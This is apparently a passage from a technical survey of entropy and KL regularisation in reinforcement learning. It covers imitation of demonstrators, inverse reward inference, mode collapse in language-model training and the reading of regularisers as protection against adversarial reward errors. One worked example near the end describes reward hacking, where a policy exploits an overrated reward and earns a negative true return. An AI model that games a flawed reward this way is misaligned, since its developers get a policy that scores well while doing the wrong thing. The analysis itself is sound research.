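If the means differ by 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.1, the divergence is 12.5 nats. If the clone's standard deviation falls to 0.01, the divergence rises to about 1,300 nats. The gradient that pulls the policy towards the clone also grows, in proportion to 1/σ0².

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that the variance of neural clones was small near the demonstrations and collapsed almost to zero further away. Training fits the network to the recorded states and does not directly constrain its output elsewhere. The penalty for deviating from the clone is therefore most severe where the clone's predictions are worst.

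To isolate the effect, the researchers took a clone whose average actions earned 60% of the best possible reward and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 everywhere. Lower variances led to larger penalties, larger gradients and worse policies. Variances below 0.001 caused arithmetic overflow.

Setting a minimum variance prevents overflow, but the clone is then as confident in unfamiliar states as it is near the demonstrations, and the penalty keeps pulling the policy towards poor actions. All the neural clones in the main comparisons already had a minimum variance of about 0.01.

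Rudner and colleagues replaced the neural clone with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the action in a new state by comparing that state with every recorded one. If there is only one recorded state, and its similarity to the new state is k on a scale from 0 to 1, the variance of the prediction is 1 − k² in suitable units. The variance is 0 at the recorded state, 0.75 where the similarity is 0.5, and 1 where there is no similarity.

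On a task where a simulated hand had to open a door, with 25 demonstrations and a reward only for success, the new method reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 interactions. The best earlier method needed four times as many. In a further test, all the reference policies had the same average actions, which opened the door about 80% of the time, and differed only in their variance. Training with the Gaussian process's variance reached nearly 100% success. With variances from neural networks, success never exceeded 20%, so the penalty made the learner far worse than the policy it was imitating. This is strong evidence that the variance caused the poor performance, though it comes from a single task.

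The Gaussian process also takes longer to evaluate as the number of recordings grows. On a running task, a round of training that otherwise took 12 seconds took 16 with 1,000 recorded steps and 47 with 15,000. The extra data may not be necessary, since a single demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as 15 of them.

### Deciding when to imitate

Even a well-calibrated clone copies its demonstrators' mistakes. With a fixed β, the penalty keeps pulling the policy towards those mistakes after the learner has found better actions. An earlier method, the Q-filter, avoids this by imitating a demonstrated action only if the critic gives it a higher value than the learner's own action. But the critic's estimates are unreliable early in training, and a tiny change in them can switch imitation on or off.

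Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, train several critics and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. One version of their method, SPReD, weights imitation by the probability that the demonstrated action is better:

p = Φ( (Q_demo − Q_policy) / √(σ²_demo + σ²_policy) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and each Q and σ is the mean and standard deviation of the critics' estimates. Suppose the demonstrated action has an estimated value of 5.2 and the learner's own has 5.0. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the weight is 0.68. If they are 0.05, it is 0.998. The Q-filter would imitate at full strength in both cases. A second version uses a weight that increases with the size of the advantage relative to the uncertainty, and is zero when the learner's own action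 looks at least as good.

The weight multiplies the squared difference between the learner's action and the demonstrated one, so SPReD has no KL penalty and no separate clone. If the critics' estimates become accurate, the weight on inferior actions approaches zero in the first version, and the second version stops imitating them altogether.

The researchers compared methods on eight simulated robot tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the goal. The largest gain came in stacking two blocks with 100 demonstrations. After 10 million steps, the second version of SPReD succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 14% for a Q-filter with several critics and 6% for RLPD, which mixes demonstrations into its training data. Ordinary reinforcement learning without demonstrations succeeded about 1% of the time.

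Zhu and colleagues emphasise a 14-fold improvement over RLPD, but the improvement over the stronger Q-filter is about sixfold. The gains on other tasks were often small. SPReD's second version scored 98% on pushing an object, compared with 97% for RLPD, and 83% on rotating a block, compared with 86% for the Q-filter with several critics. Graded imitation seems to help most on long tasks, where the critics are slow to become reliable.

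### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

So far we have assumed that the reward is known. Inverse reinforcement learning has to infer it, which is almost impossible without entropy. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

An entropy bonus makes the demonstrator's probabilities informative about reward. In a single decision with a bonus of known weight α, α log π(a) equals the reward minus a constant, so ratios of probabilities give differences in reward. For the demonstrator who chose three actions with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and with α = 1, the second and third actions must be worth 1.03 and 2.64 less than the first. If α is unknown, the probabilities determine only the ratios between these differences.

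Over many steps, more ambiguity remains. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, show that the rewards consistent with a policy π are exactly those of the form

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + f(s) − γ E[f(s′)],

where f can be any function of the state (subject to a technical condition). Each choice of f gives the states different soft values but leads to the same optimal policy. Over a whole episode, the terms in f cancel except for the one at the starting state, which the policy can't change.

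For example, suppose a demonstrator turns left 90% of the time, which leads to room A, and otherwise turns right, which leads to room B. With α = 1 and no discounting, a reward of log 9 ≈ 2.2 explains this behaviour whether it is given for turning left or for being in room A. If a builder swaps the two rooms, the first explanation predicts that the demonstrator will still turn left 90% of the time, while the second predicts a right turn 90% of the time. Recordings from the original building cannot show which explanation is correct, however many there are.

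Belomestny and colleagues first estimate the demonstrator's policy, then use a least-squares rule to pick one reward from the family. This makes the reward unique and lets them prove how quickly the estimate improves with more data. But the rule is a convention, and they don't claim that it finds the demonstrator's true reward.

The ambiguity is harmless when the aim is to imitate the demonstrator in the same environment. Adversarial imitation learning alternates between finding a reward function that scores the demonstrator higher than the learner and training the learner to score higher on it. This addresses drift, because the learner loses reward when it spends time in states that the demonstrator avoids.

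Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, add a KL penalty on the policy and a quadratic penalty on the reward. They prove that with K episodes of practice and N demonstrations, the error falls in proportion to 1/K + 1/N. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε episodes and 1/ε demonstrations, whereas similar methods without these penalties need on the order of 1/ε² of each in the worst case. However, the new bound is on error in the regularised objective, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Zhou and colleagues also note that cloning can achieve the 1/ε rate without any practice if the demonstrator is deterministic.

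### When demonstrations call for less entropy

The goal isn't always to reproduce the demonstrator's whole distribution. A mathematics problem may have many correct solutions, while the training data contains just one of them. If a program will check only whether the answer is right, a language model has to avoid wrong solutions, but it doesn't have to match the demonstrator's mix of solutions.

*Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) shows that cloning can fail even when every demonstration is correct. Suppose each question has three possible answers, the first two are correct, and the demonstrator picks either of those with equal probability. The learner can choose the demonstrator's own policy, with probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0), or a policy that gives 5/8 to one correct answer, 1/8 to the other and 1/4 to the wrong one. With the second kind of policy, the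 learner can decide separately for each question which correct answer gets the 5/8.

If all the questions in the training data are different, the learner can always assign probability 5/8 to the answer it saw. That fits the data better than 1/2, so cloning selects a policy that is wrong a quarter of the time. More data doesn't help, because for any amount of data, the set of questions can be large enough that few repeat.

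An entropy penalty can reverse this choice. The correct policy has an entropy of 0.69 and the faulty one 0.90. Their average losses on the training data are 0.69 and 0.47, respectively. Adding λ times the entropy to the loss therefore favours the correct policy once λ exceeds about 1.08. Dhanakshirur and colleagues prove a more general result for a related penalty that approaches a count of the answers with positive probability. Their proof assumes the learner can represent a demonstrator who never gives a wrong answer. A standard language model cannot do this exactly, because it gives every possible text some probability. The theorem therefore supports the idea but does not strictly apply to the models they trained.

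In the experiments, models were fine-tuned on demonstrations with an ordinary entropy penalty on each token. The table shows the share of problems solved in a single attempt.

| Test | Model size | Without penalty (%) | Best result with penalty (%) | Weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.5 billion | 49.1 | 58.2 | 8 |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 1.5 billion | 52.7 | 57.1 | 1 |
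| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 7 billion | 42.0 | 47.2 | 4 |

The gains are much larger than the variation between runs, but the best weight varies widely. On the Python test, accuracy fell back to 53.8% when the weight reached 6. The gains largely disappeared when the mathematics training data contained only final answers, which fits the explanation that the penalty matters when there are several ways to reach a correct answer.

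An entropy bonus suits a learner that will test its attempts, because the reward can then lower the probability of the wrong ones. Training on demonstrations alone lacks this correction, so any probability the model gives to wrong answers stays there. The experiments measured only single attempts, and a model with lower entropy may solve fewer problems than one with higher entropy when both are allowed many attempts. If a developer used the lower-entropy model as the reference policy for reinforcement learning, the KL penalty would preserve its narrower range of correct solutions.

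## What the KL penalty asks of a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, but developers usually score its response as a whole. The penalties on single tokens add up to the KL divergence between distributions over complete responses, and no chance events intervene between one token and the next. We can therefore treat a whole response y as a single action. For a given prompt, the optimal model is

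π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

### The original model as a prior

Suppose a model curses in 10% of its responses, and the reward is −1 for a response that curses and 0 for any other. With β = 1, the optimal model curses 3.9% of the time, and with β = 0.1 about 5 times in a million. In both cases, the clean responses keep their original relative proportions.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward. With β = 1, the update is like having a judge approve every clean response and 37% of those that curse. The optimal model's responses have the same distribution as the original model's approved responses. A smaller β corresponds to a stricter judge. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a very weak penalty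 amounts to treating the evidence as absolute truth, while a strong one makes the update modest.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the whole trajectory of an AI agent. But if the agent's environment responds unpredictably, the posterior also makes lucky responses more likely than they really are, as in the gambling example, so in general no policy can match it exactly.

Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian view to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. In tasks from translation to writing code, training for reward alone has made models repetitive and less fluent. Better exploration wouldn't help, because the optimal model itself has this problem. They argue that a perfect reward wouldn't help either, because a language model should represent a range of text even if one response is best.

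The Bayesian view also separates choosing a target distribution from getting a model to produce it. Training with a KL penalty is one way to approximate the posterior. A developer could instead sample from the original model and discard responses with the right probabilities, which shows what the target looks like before any training. (This becomes impractical when good responses are rare.)

Korbak and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for language models. They argue that it produces degenerate text without a KL penalty, whereas some methods that match a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning. The first claim is now less convincing, because several leading recipes train without a KL penalty.

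They also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why, in training from human preferences, reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence. Optimal policies show this relationship if rewards under the original model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, because they then reach the earlier limit on the gain, σ√(2K) for a divergence of K. It is less clear why policies partway through training should show it too.

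### Why stay near web text?

In a forum discussion included in *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, a reader objected that staying close to the original distribution is a hack, and that it would be better to state what one wants and optimise that. Someone who wants the shortest path through a maze has no use for a selection of longer ones. Someone who wants ten different solutions could reward each attempt for succeeding where the earlier ones failed. Repeated answers would then score badly, so training would favour varied attempts without relying on the model's closeness to web text.

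Tomek Korbak replied that web text may be valuable in itself, since it contains human knowledge, rules of reasoning and values. If it is already roughly what people want, training only has to make adjustments, and the learned reward only has to be accurate on similar text. A good Bayesian also wouldn't trust a learned reward completely. Korbak conceded that much depends on the system's purpose. Staying close to web text may be worthwhile in itself for a system that answers questions from human knowledge, but may be only a means to an end for one that acts in the world.

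The reply is a good defence of the prior when the reward is unreliable. It is weaker when a program can check the answers, because there is then less reason to distrust the reward. It is also a weaker defence of the prior as a source of variety, because the original model's mix of answers reflects how often people write things, which may not be the mix a developer wants.

### An optimum with little variety

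With no entropy bonus, the earlier formula for the ratio of two probabilities becomes, in logarithms:

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

GX-Chen and colleagues use this equation to show that the optimum often has little variety. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 adds 100 to the log-ratio, which multiplies the ratio by about 10^43. The better response would still be far more likely even if the original model wrote the other one a billion billion times as often.

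*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that a KL penalty keeps every response's probability above zero, provided the original model does. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on one kind of answer, but this doesn't follow from the proof, because a response with a probability of 10^−43 will never appear in practice.

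Correct answers that earn the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other at any β, and those odds can be very uneven for long responses. If two 1,000-token proofs differ by just 0.01 in average log-probability per token, one is about 22,000 times as likely as the other. If every correct proof earns the same reward, the total probabilities of the correct proofs that use each of two strategies also keep their original ratio.

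If the rarer response has the higher reward, β decides which one the optimum favours. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two good groups of responses, in which a typical response earns 0.75 in one group and 1 in the other. The original policy makes the first response about 6.7 times as likely as the second, a difference of 1.90 in log-probability. They become equally likely when

β = (1 − 0.75)/1.90 ≈ 0.13.

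At β = 0.15, the better response is still only 0.79 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.10, it is 1.8 times as likely, and at β = 0.01, about 10 billion times. Raising β well above 0.13 keeps a substantial probability on both responses but also leaves more probability on bad ones. The β that makes two responses equally likely depends on their rewards and original probabilities, so one β generally can't balance every pair on every prompt.

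The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of KL weights and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the original model favoured.

The optimum can't fully explain this result. Both numbers earn the same reward, so a model that sometimes chose 2 before training should still sometimes choose it at the optimum. Some runs settled on 2, the less likely number. The training process must have removed variety that the objective would have kept.

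### What forward KL changes

A penalty on KL(π0‖π) becomes large when the trained model drops responses that the original model gives, so it might seem the natural way to preserve variety. To find its optimum, set the derivative of the objective to zero, with a multiplier Λ that makes the probabilities sum to one. This gives r(y) + βπ0(y)/π(y) = Λ, and therefore

π(y) = β π0(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is larger than the highest reward. The table compares the two directions for the earlier demonstrator, who takes three actions with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 0.5 and 1.

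| KL weight β | Optimum with KL(π‖π0) | Optimum with KL(π0‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 0.53, 0.31, 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.06, 0.27, 0.66 | 0.14, 0.10, 0.76 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000, 0.0000, 1.0000 | 0.0007, 0.0005, 0.9988 |

When β is small, the probability of inferior actions shrinks in proportion to β with forward KL, but exponentially with reverse KL. However, the forward KL penalty also keeps bad actions likely if they were common to begin with. At β = 0.2, the worst action is more likely than the middle one. If two answers earn the same reward, Λ − r is the same for both, so they keep their original odds relative to each other, as they do with reverse KL.

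GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that maximising reward with a forward KL penalty is not, in general, equivalent to minimising forward KL towards any fixed target. So the usual intuition that forward KL covers every peak of a target doesn't carry over to this objective. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, they conclude that under common settings both directions of the KL penalty tend to concentrate the optimum on a single high-reward region.

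It isn't always clear which direction of KL a training program uses. GX-Chen and colleagues cite evidence that GRPO may have estimated forward KL when its designers intended reverse KL. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to weight the data so that each version of the penalty gives the correct gradient.

### Raising the reward of rare good answers

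GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the optimum itself is varied. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works on each batch of responses:

1. Choose a threshold for what counts as a good response.
2. Among the good responses, find the one that the original model makes most likely, and call it z.
3. Replace the reward of every good response y with r(z) + β log(π0(z)/π0(y)), and leave the other rewards alone.

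Substituting the new reward into the formula for the optimum cancels π0(y), so all good responses become equally likely. The change in reward is often tiny. If one correct proof is 14 times as likely as another under π0 and β = 0.01, the rarer proof's reward rises from 1 to 1.026. Among good responses, the adjustment turns the KL penalty into an entropy bonus of weight β.

Taken literally, this target has a flaw when a program checks only the final answer. A correct answer after a page of nonsense then counts as good, and there are far more such responses than clear solutions. The experiments don't show this problem, probably because training starts from a sensible model and stops well short of the optimum.

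In the task of choosing 1 or 2, many runs with MARA produced the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the format. A second test trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on open-ended questions, using a learned reward. The table compares the training algorithm RLOO with and without MARA. The second column gives the score from a separate reward model, and the third gives the average number of distinct answers out of ten.

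| Model | Separate reward model | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the scores and 0.25 for the counts, so the gain in distinct answers is modestly convincing for the forward KL version only. A separate measure of variety in meaning didn't improve over RLOO and stayed below the original model's level.

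The third test was to design drug molecules using at most 10,000 reward evaluations. On one task, MARA found an average of 6,834 different molecules above a quality threshold, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. On a harder task with a higher threshold, it found 1,235, compared with 1,098. But a different setting of the standard method found 1,488 on the harder task, more than any setting of MARA. The evidence for MARA is strongest in the task with two equally correct answers, where the theory applies most directly.

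*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also changes the reward, dividing it by the outcome's current probability. If two correct outcomes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their rewards of 1 become about 1.1 and 10, so training makes the rarer one more likely. This continues until the probabilities are proportional to the original rewards. A KL penalty is then needed only to control how close the model stays to the original, so its weight doesn't have to be tuned to prevent collapse.

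### Rehearsing what the model already knows

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue for forward KL and for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two policies with their average. Before training, they sample several answers to each prompt from the original model and set aside the prompts it nearly always answers correctly. They train the model for reward on the remaining prompts, with no KL penalty. On the prompts they set aside, they train it only to stay close to the original model, using saved correct answers. With forward KL, this amounts to supervised learning on those answers.

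They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries in SQL. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on Bird (the training benchmark), Spider (a different set of database questions) and mathematics tests. "One" means a single attempt, choosing the most likely token at every step, and "16" means at least one success in 16 attempts. The mathematics scores are averages over six tests, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

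| Training | Bird, one | Bird, 16 | Spider, one | Spider, 16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Rehearsal, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Rehearsal, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

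On Bird, reverse KL preserves multi-attempt success as well as forward KL rehearsal does. The benefit of rehearsal appears on tasks outside the training data. Compared with GRPO, rehearsal prevents about a third of the loss on Spider with 16 attempts and nearly all of the loss in mathematics.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence's direction, because the reverse KL penalty was applied during reward training, with no separate rehearsal. Li and colleagues provide better evidence by testing a family of divergences between the two directions. As they moved from near reverse KL to forward KL, success within 16 attempts rose from 69.1% to 71.6% on Bird and from 80.1% to 85.7% on Spider.

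Rehearsing on only 8% of the data, the prompts that the model had answered correctly eight times out of eight, was enough. The model then scored 61.4% on Bird with one attempt and 73.5% with 16. Using every prompt for both reward and rehearsal raised the 16-attempt score to 76.6%, above the original model's, but lowered the single-attempt score to 57.4%.

Averaged over several attempts, a Qwen model trained on mathematics scored 70.4% with forward KL rehearsal and 70.7% with Jensen–Shannon, compared with 67.7% with GRPO and 68.0% with reverse KL.

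Li and colleagues agree with GX-Chen and colleagues that the usual weak reverse KL penalty doesn't protect variety, but they disagree about why. Li and colleagues say that reverse KL inherently drives a model towards a single solution. In one of their experiments, a model that began with five styles of SQL solution gave mostly one style after training with reverse KL, but kept several with forward KL. However, the log-ratio formula implies that equally successful styles would keep their original odds relative to each other at the reverse KL optimum. So either some styles succeeded more often than others, or training removed some styles along the way.

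The two papers' results on forward KL are easier to reconcile because they apply it in different settings. GX-Chen and colleagues analyse it as a penalty on the same responses that earn reward. Li and colleagues use it without reward on prompts the model has already mastered, where keeping the original model's mix of correct answers minimises it. This rehearsal can therefore preserve existing variety, while GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, can also make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

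### Which recipes keep the penalty

GRPO usually includes a KL penalty for diverging from the original model, while DAPO removes it. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert reports that by 2026 the penalty was disappearing from recipes for agents that use tools. The developers of GLM-5 removed it so that the model would improve faster. Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model.

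In TMax, a recipe for agents that work through a computer's command line, Lambert and colleagues found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward, so they set β to zero. Some training code, such as open-instruct, keeps the penalty, with a fixed β of 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues keep the penalty but periodically update the reference model. As in mirror descent, repeated updates weaken the original model's influence. Their full method improved accuracy on AIME competition problems by up to 6 percentage points over DAPO. It also corrects the KL gradient and limits the weight of outdated samples, so it is unclear how much the updates contributed.

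One reason to drop the penalty is that a program that checks answers is much harder to exploit than a learned reward. Another is that the model may stay fairly close to the original without it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training at a chosen divergence. Lambert also cites experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which reinforcement learning tended to find solutions near the original model because it trains on the model's own responses. In these experiments, the divergence KL(π0‖π) on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much models forgot. This tendency protects the model only partly, since GRPO without a penalty still led to the 8-point loss in mathematics.

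Agents have also made another kind of drift a more urgent problem. Their tasks can take more than 20 turns, and the model may change during an attempt. The software that generates responses can also assign slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on them. In TMax, training was stable with fewer than 5 turns and less stable beyond 10.

Newer methods therefore limit the divergence between the model being trained and the version that generated the data. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimisation, for example, estimates this divergence for each token and leaves out of the update any token whose divergence is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi use similar filters. Like other limits relative to a recent policy, these methods stabilise training without keeping the model close to its original range of answers.

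## When a regulariser protects against a wrong reward

Developers who drop the KL penalty usually trust their reward. When they have reason to doubt it, the penalty guarantees that a policy's average reward won't fall below its regularised score, even if an adversary changes the rewards in the worst possible way within certain limits.

### A game against an opponent

Suppose an opponent sees the policy π and then subtracts an amount δ(a) from the reward of each action. A negative δ(a) raises the reward. The opponent may choose any changes that satisfy

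Σ π0(a) exp(δ(a)/β) ≤ 1.

The lowest average reward the opponent can force is then

min over δ of E_π[r − δ] = E[r] − β KL(π‖π0).

To see why, let q(a) = π0(a) exp(δ(a)/β). These numbers sum to at most 1, so the KL divergence from π to q cannot be negative. Written out, it is KL(π‖π0) − E_π[δ]/β, so the opponent can lower the average reward by at most β KL(π‖π0). The opponent achieves this when q equals π, which means choosing

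δ(a) = β log(π(a)/π0(a)).

The worst changes therefore lower the reward of actions that the policy takes more often than the reference does, and raise the reward of those it takes less often. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives this result for KL and a wider family of divergences.

The table applies it to the earlier demonstrator, with β = 0.2 and the optimal regularised policy.

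| Action | π0 | Reward r | π* | Worst δ | Altered reward r − δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.05 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

All three altered rewards are about 0.48, so changing the policy would not help against this opponent. Other policies guarantee less. Always taking the third action guarantees 0.40, because the opponent can cut its reward by 0.2 log 20 ≈ 0.60. Copying the demonstrator guarantees only 0.175, although the opponent cannot lower its reward.

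In a task with many steps, the limit on the opponent applies in every state, and Q(s,a) replaces the reward. At the optimum, the worst δ is Q(s,a) − V(s), and subtracting it makes every action in s worth V(s).

Equal payoffs are typical of games in which a player has to randomise. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors is easy to beat, as Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, point out in an early version of this argument for entropy. They also show that randomness helps when the goal is hidden and the agent repeats the same policy until it succeeds. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar otherwise. Always looking left may never find it. The best fixed policy looks left two-thirds of the time and needs 1.8 attempts on average. (An agent that remembers where it has looked needs only 1.2.)

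### Which errors the guarantee covers

The opponent can lower the reward for a single action by at most β log(1/π0(a)), which is 0.07, 0.28 and 0.60 for the three actions in the example. This limit is larger for actions the demonstrator takes less often, so the KL penalty suits a reward that is least reliable for those actions, as is likely when designers learn the reward from human data.

However, the opponent has to pay for each cut by raising other rewards. If the third action's reward is too high and the other two are correct, the error is already outside the set, however small it is. The guarantee then weakens gradually. Subtracting a constant from δ brings any set of errors back within the limit, which gives

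E_π[r − δ] ≥ E[r] − β KL(π‖π0) − β log Σ π0(a) exp(δ(a)/β).

If the third action is really worth 0.7 instead of 1, the last term is 0.03 and the guarantee falls from 0.48 to 0.45. The policy actually earns 0.60. If the third action is worth −1, the last term is 1.40 and the guarantee is −0.92. The policy then earns −0.53, while copying the demonstrator would have earned 0.075. This is reward hacking, and a penalty of this weight does not prevent it. With β = 1, the optimal policy would have earned 0.06 in the same case.

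A larger weight β always enlarges the set of reward errors the opponent can choose from. As β approaches zero, the opponent cannot lower any reward. As β grows, the constraint on the opponent approaches a requirement that its changes not lower the demonstrator's average reward.

With a plain entropy bonus, the limit becomes Σ exp(δ(a)/α) ≤ 1, with no reference probabilities. Every term must then be at most 1, so the opponent can only raise rewards, and even leaving them all unchanged breaks the limit. Brekelmans and colleagues avoid this by treating the bonus as a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, which lets the opponent keep the original reward or make some reductions.

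*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) generalises the game to any objective that is concave in the occupancy measure. The regulariser determines how heavily the opponent is penalised for each change to the reward. A policy that is optimal for the regularised objective is also optimal for ordinary reinforcement learning with the worst-case reward. The result also covers imitation and state entropy, even when the designer supplies no reward.

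Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, work in the other direction, starting from a set of possible errors and calculating the penalty that protects against them. The table lists their main cases, with weights of 1 in every case except the first.

| Possible changes to the rewards in a state | Matching penalty |
|---|---|
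| Any changes whose squares sum to at most ρ² | ρ √(Σ π(a)²) |
| Each changes by −log(π(a)/π0(a)) or more | KL(π‖π0) |
| Each changes by log(1/π(a)) or more | −H(π) |
| Each changes by (1 − π(a))/2 or more | (Σ π(a)² − 1)/2, the negative Tsallis entropy |

Only the set in the first row is fixed in advance. The others depend on the policy, so a designer can't just check that they cover a list of plausible errors. The KL set here is smaller than the one in Brekelmans and colleagues' analysis but has the same worst case, so a regulariser doesn't correspond to just one set of errors.

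The choice of set can greatly change the policy. With the first penalty and ρ = 1, the best policy for the three actions has probabilities of about 0, 0.31 and 0.69. It never takes the demonstrator's favourite action, because this penalty does not depend on the demonstrator and treats reward errors the same way for every action. A designer who knows that some rewards are less reliable than others would need a different set.

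### Tests with altered rewards

Husain and colleagues tested entropy regularisation on a simulated pendulum that the agent has to swing upright. During training they added about 5 to every reward of −5 or below, which made poor positions look better than they were. Policies trained with some entropy regularisation scored better on the true reward than those trained without it, but an entropy weight of 1 damaged performance. A running robot showed the same pattern when they added about 3 to every reward of zero or below, with worse results at a weight of 2.5.

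These results fit the theory, but the researchers chose the errors by hand, and entropy may have helped partly by improving exploration. The tests also show that covering a larger set of errors isn't always better, because protecting against errors that don't occur reduces the reward earned.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained policies on four standard control tasks and scored them on the worst reward in the entropy set. Only the entropy-regularised policies did well. But with α = 1, the worst reward is r − log π(a|s), and its average is the objective those policies were trained on. The experiment therefore confirms that the algorithm optimises its objective, but gives little information about the errors that designers make in specifying rewards.

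### Changes in the environment

A robot may also meet an environment that differs from the one it trained in. Eysenbach and Levine extend their reward result to this case by treating a change in the transition probabilities as a change in reward. The average return in the new environment equals the average over trajectories from the old one, with each return weighted by how much more or less likely its trajectory has become. Taking logarithms turns these weights into terms added to the reward.

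The logarithm also changes what the agent has to train on. For a task with T steps and positive rewards, the theorem uses

(1/T) log r(s,a) + H(s′|s,a),

where the last term is the entropy of the next state. Training with an entropy bonus on this pessimistic reward maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return. The opponent's budget is at least the policy's total action entropy over the episode, so a larger entropy weight gives protection against larger changes.

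Much of the caution here comes from the logarithm. A fall in reward from 1 to 0.01 lowers the log reward by as much as a rise from 1 to 100 increases it. An agent that maximises the original reward plus an entropy bonus doesn't have this aversion to low rewards, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will do well on that reward in a changed environment. The next-state entropy is also hard to calculate unless it is the same everywhere.

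The experiments still used ordinary rewards, and entropy helped. In one task, Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then put a barrier in the way after training. The entropy-regularised policy had learned many routes and often got round the barrier, whereas a deterministic policy always took the same route and nearly always hit it. When the researchers instead shoved the puck at step 20 of an episode, only the policy with the largest entropy weight coped with large shoves.

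In the most demanding test, policies had to put a peg into a hole. For each policy, a search program looked for the worst place to move the hole. Policies trained with and without entropy regularisation both coped with small shifts. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the entropy-regularised policy succeeded, and neither could handle larger shifts. In tasks with altered masses, training with a large entropy weight was at least competitive with two methods designed for robustness.

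Adding noise to a deterministic policy is a poor substitute for entropy regularisation. In a navigation task with penalised regions near the start, the entropy-regularised policy acted precisely around those regions and varied its route later, which often took it round a new obstacle. The deterministic policy with added noise also got round the obstacle, but it strayed into the penalised regions on the way.

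Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, are less optimistic about action entropy. They argue that it tends to add noise around a single main route, which helps little if something blocks that route. State entropy rewards an agent for using several routes. In the game corresponding to state entropy, the opponent's changes depend on how often the agent visits each state, whereas with action entropy they depend only on the agent's choices within a state.

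Agents trained in an empty grid were tested with large walls, scattered obstacles or a moved goal. Those with state entropy did best with the walls and the moved goal, while action entropy had a slight advantage with scattered obstacles. State entropy also did better on a puck-pushing task with a wall. All the agents with state entropy also had some action entropy, so the comparison shows the benefit of adding state entropy to action entropy.

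The two papers' results probably differ partly because they used different entropy weights. Eysenbach and Levine found robustness only with fairly large weights, while Ashlag and colleagues used the largest weights that lowered performance in the original environment by less than 5%. The advantage of state entropy largely disappeared when the learner estimated the entropy from only four attempts at a time. A learner that estimates it from a single attempt can favour one long, fixed route that passes through many states.

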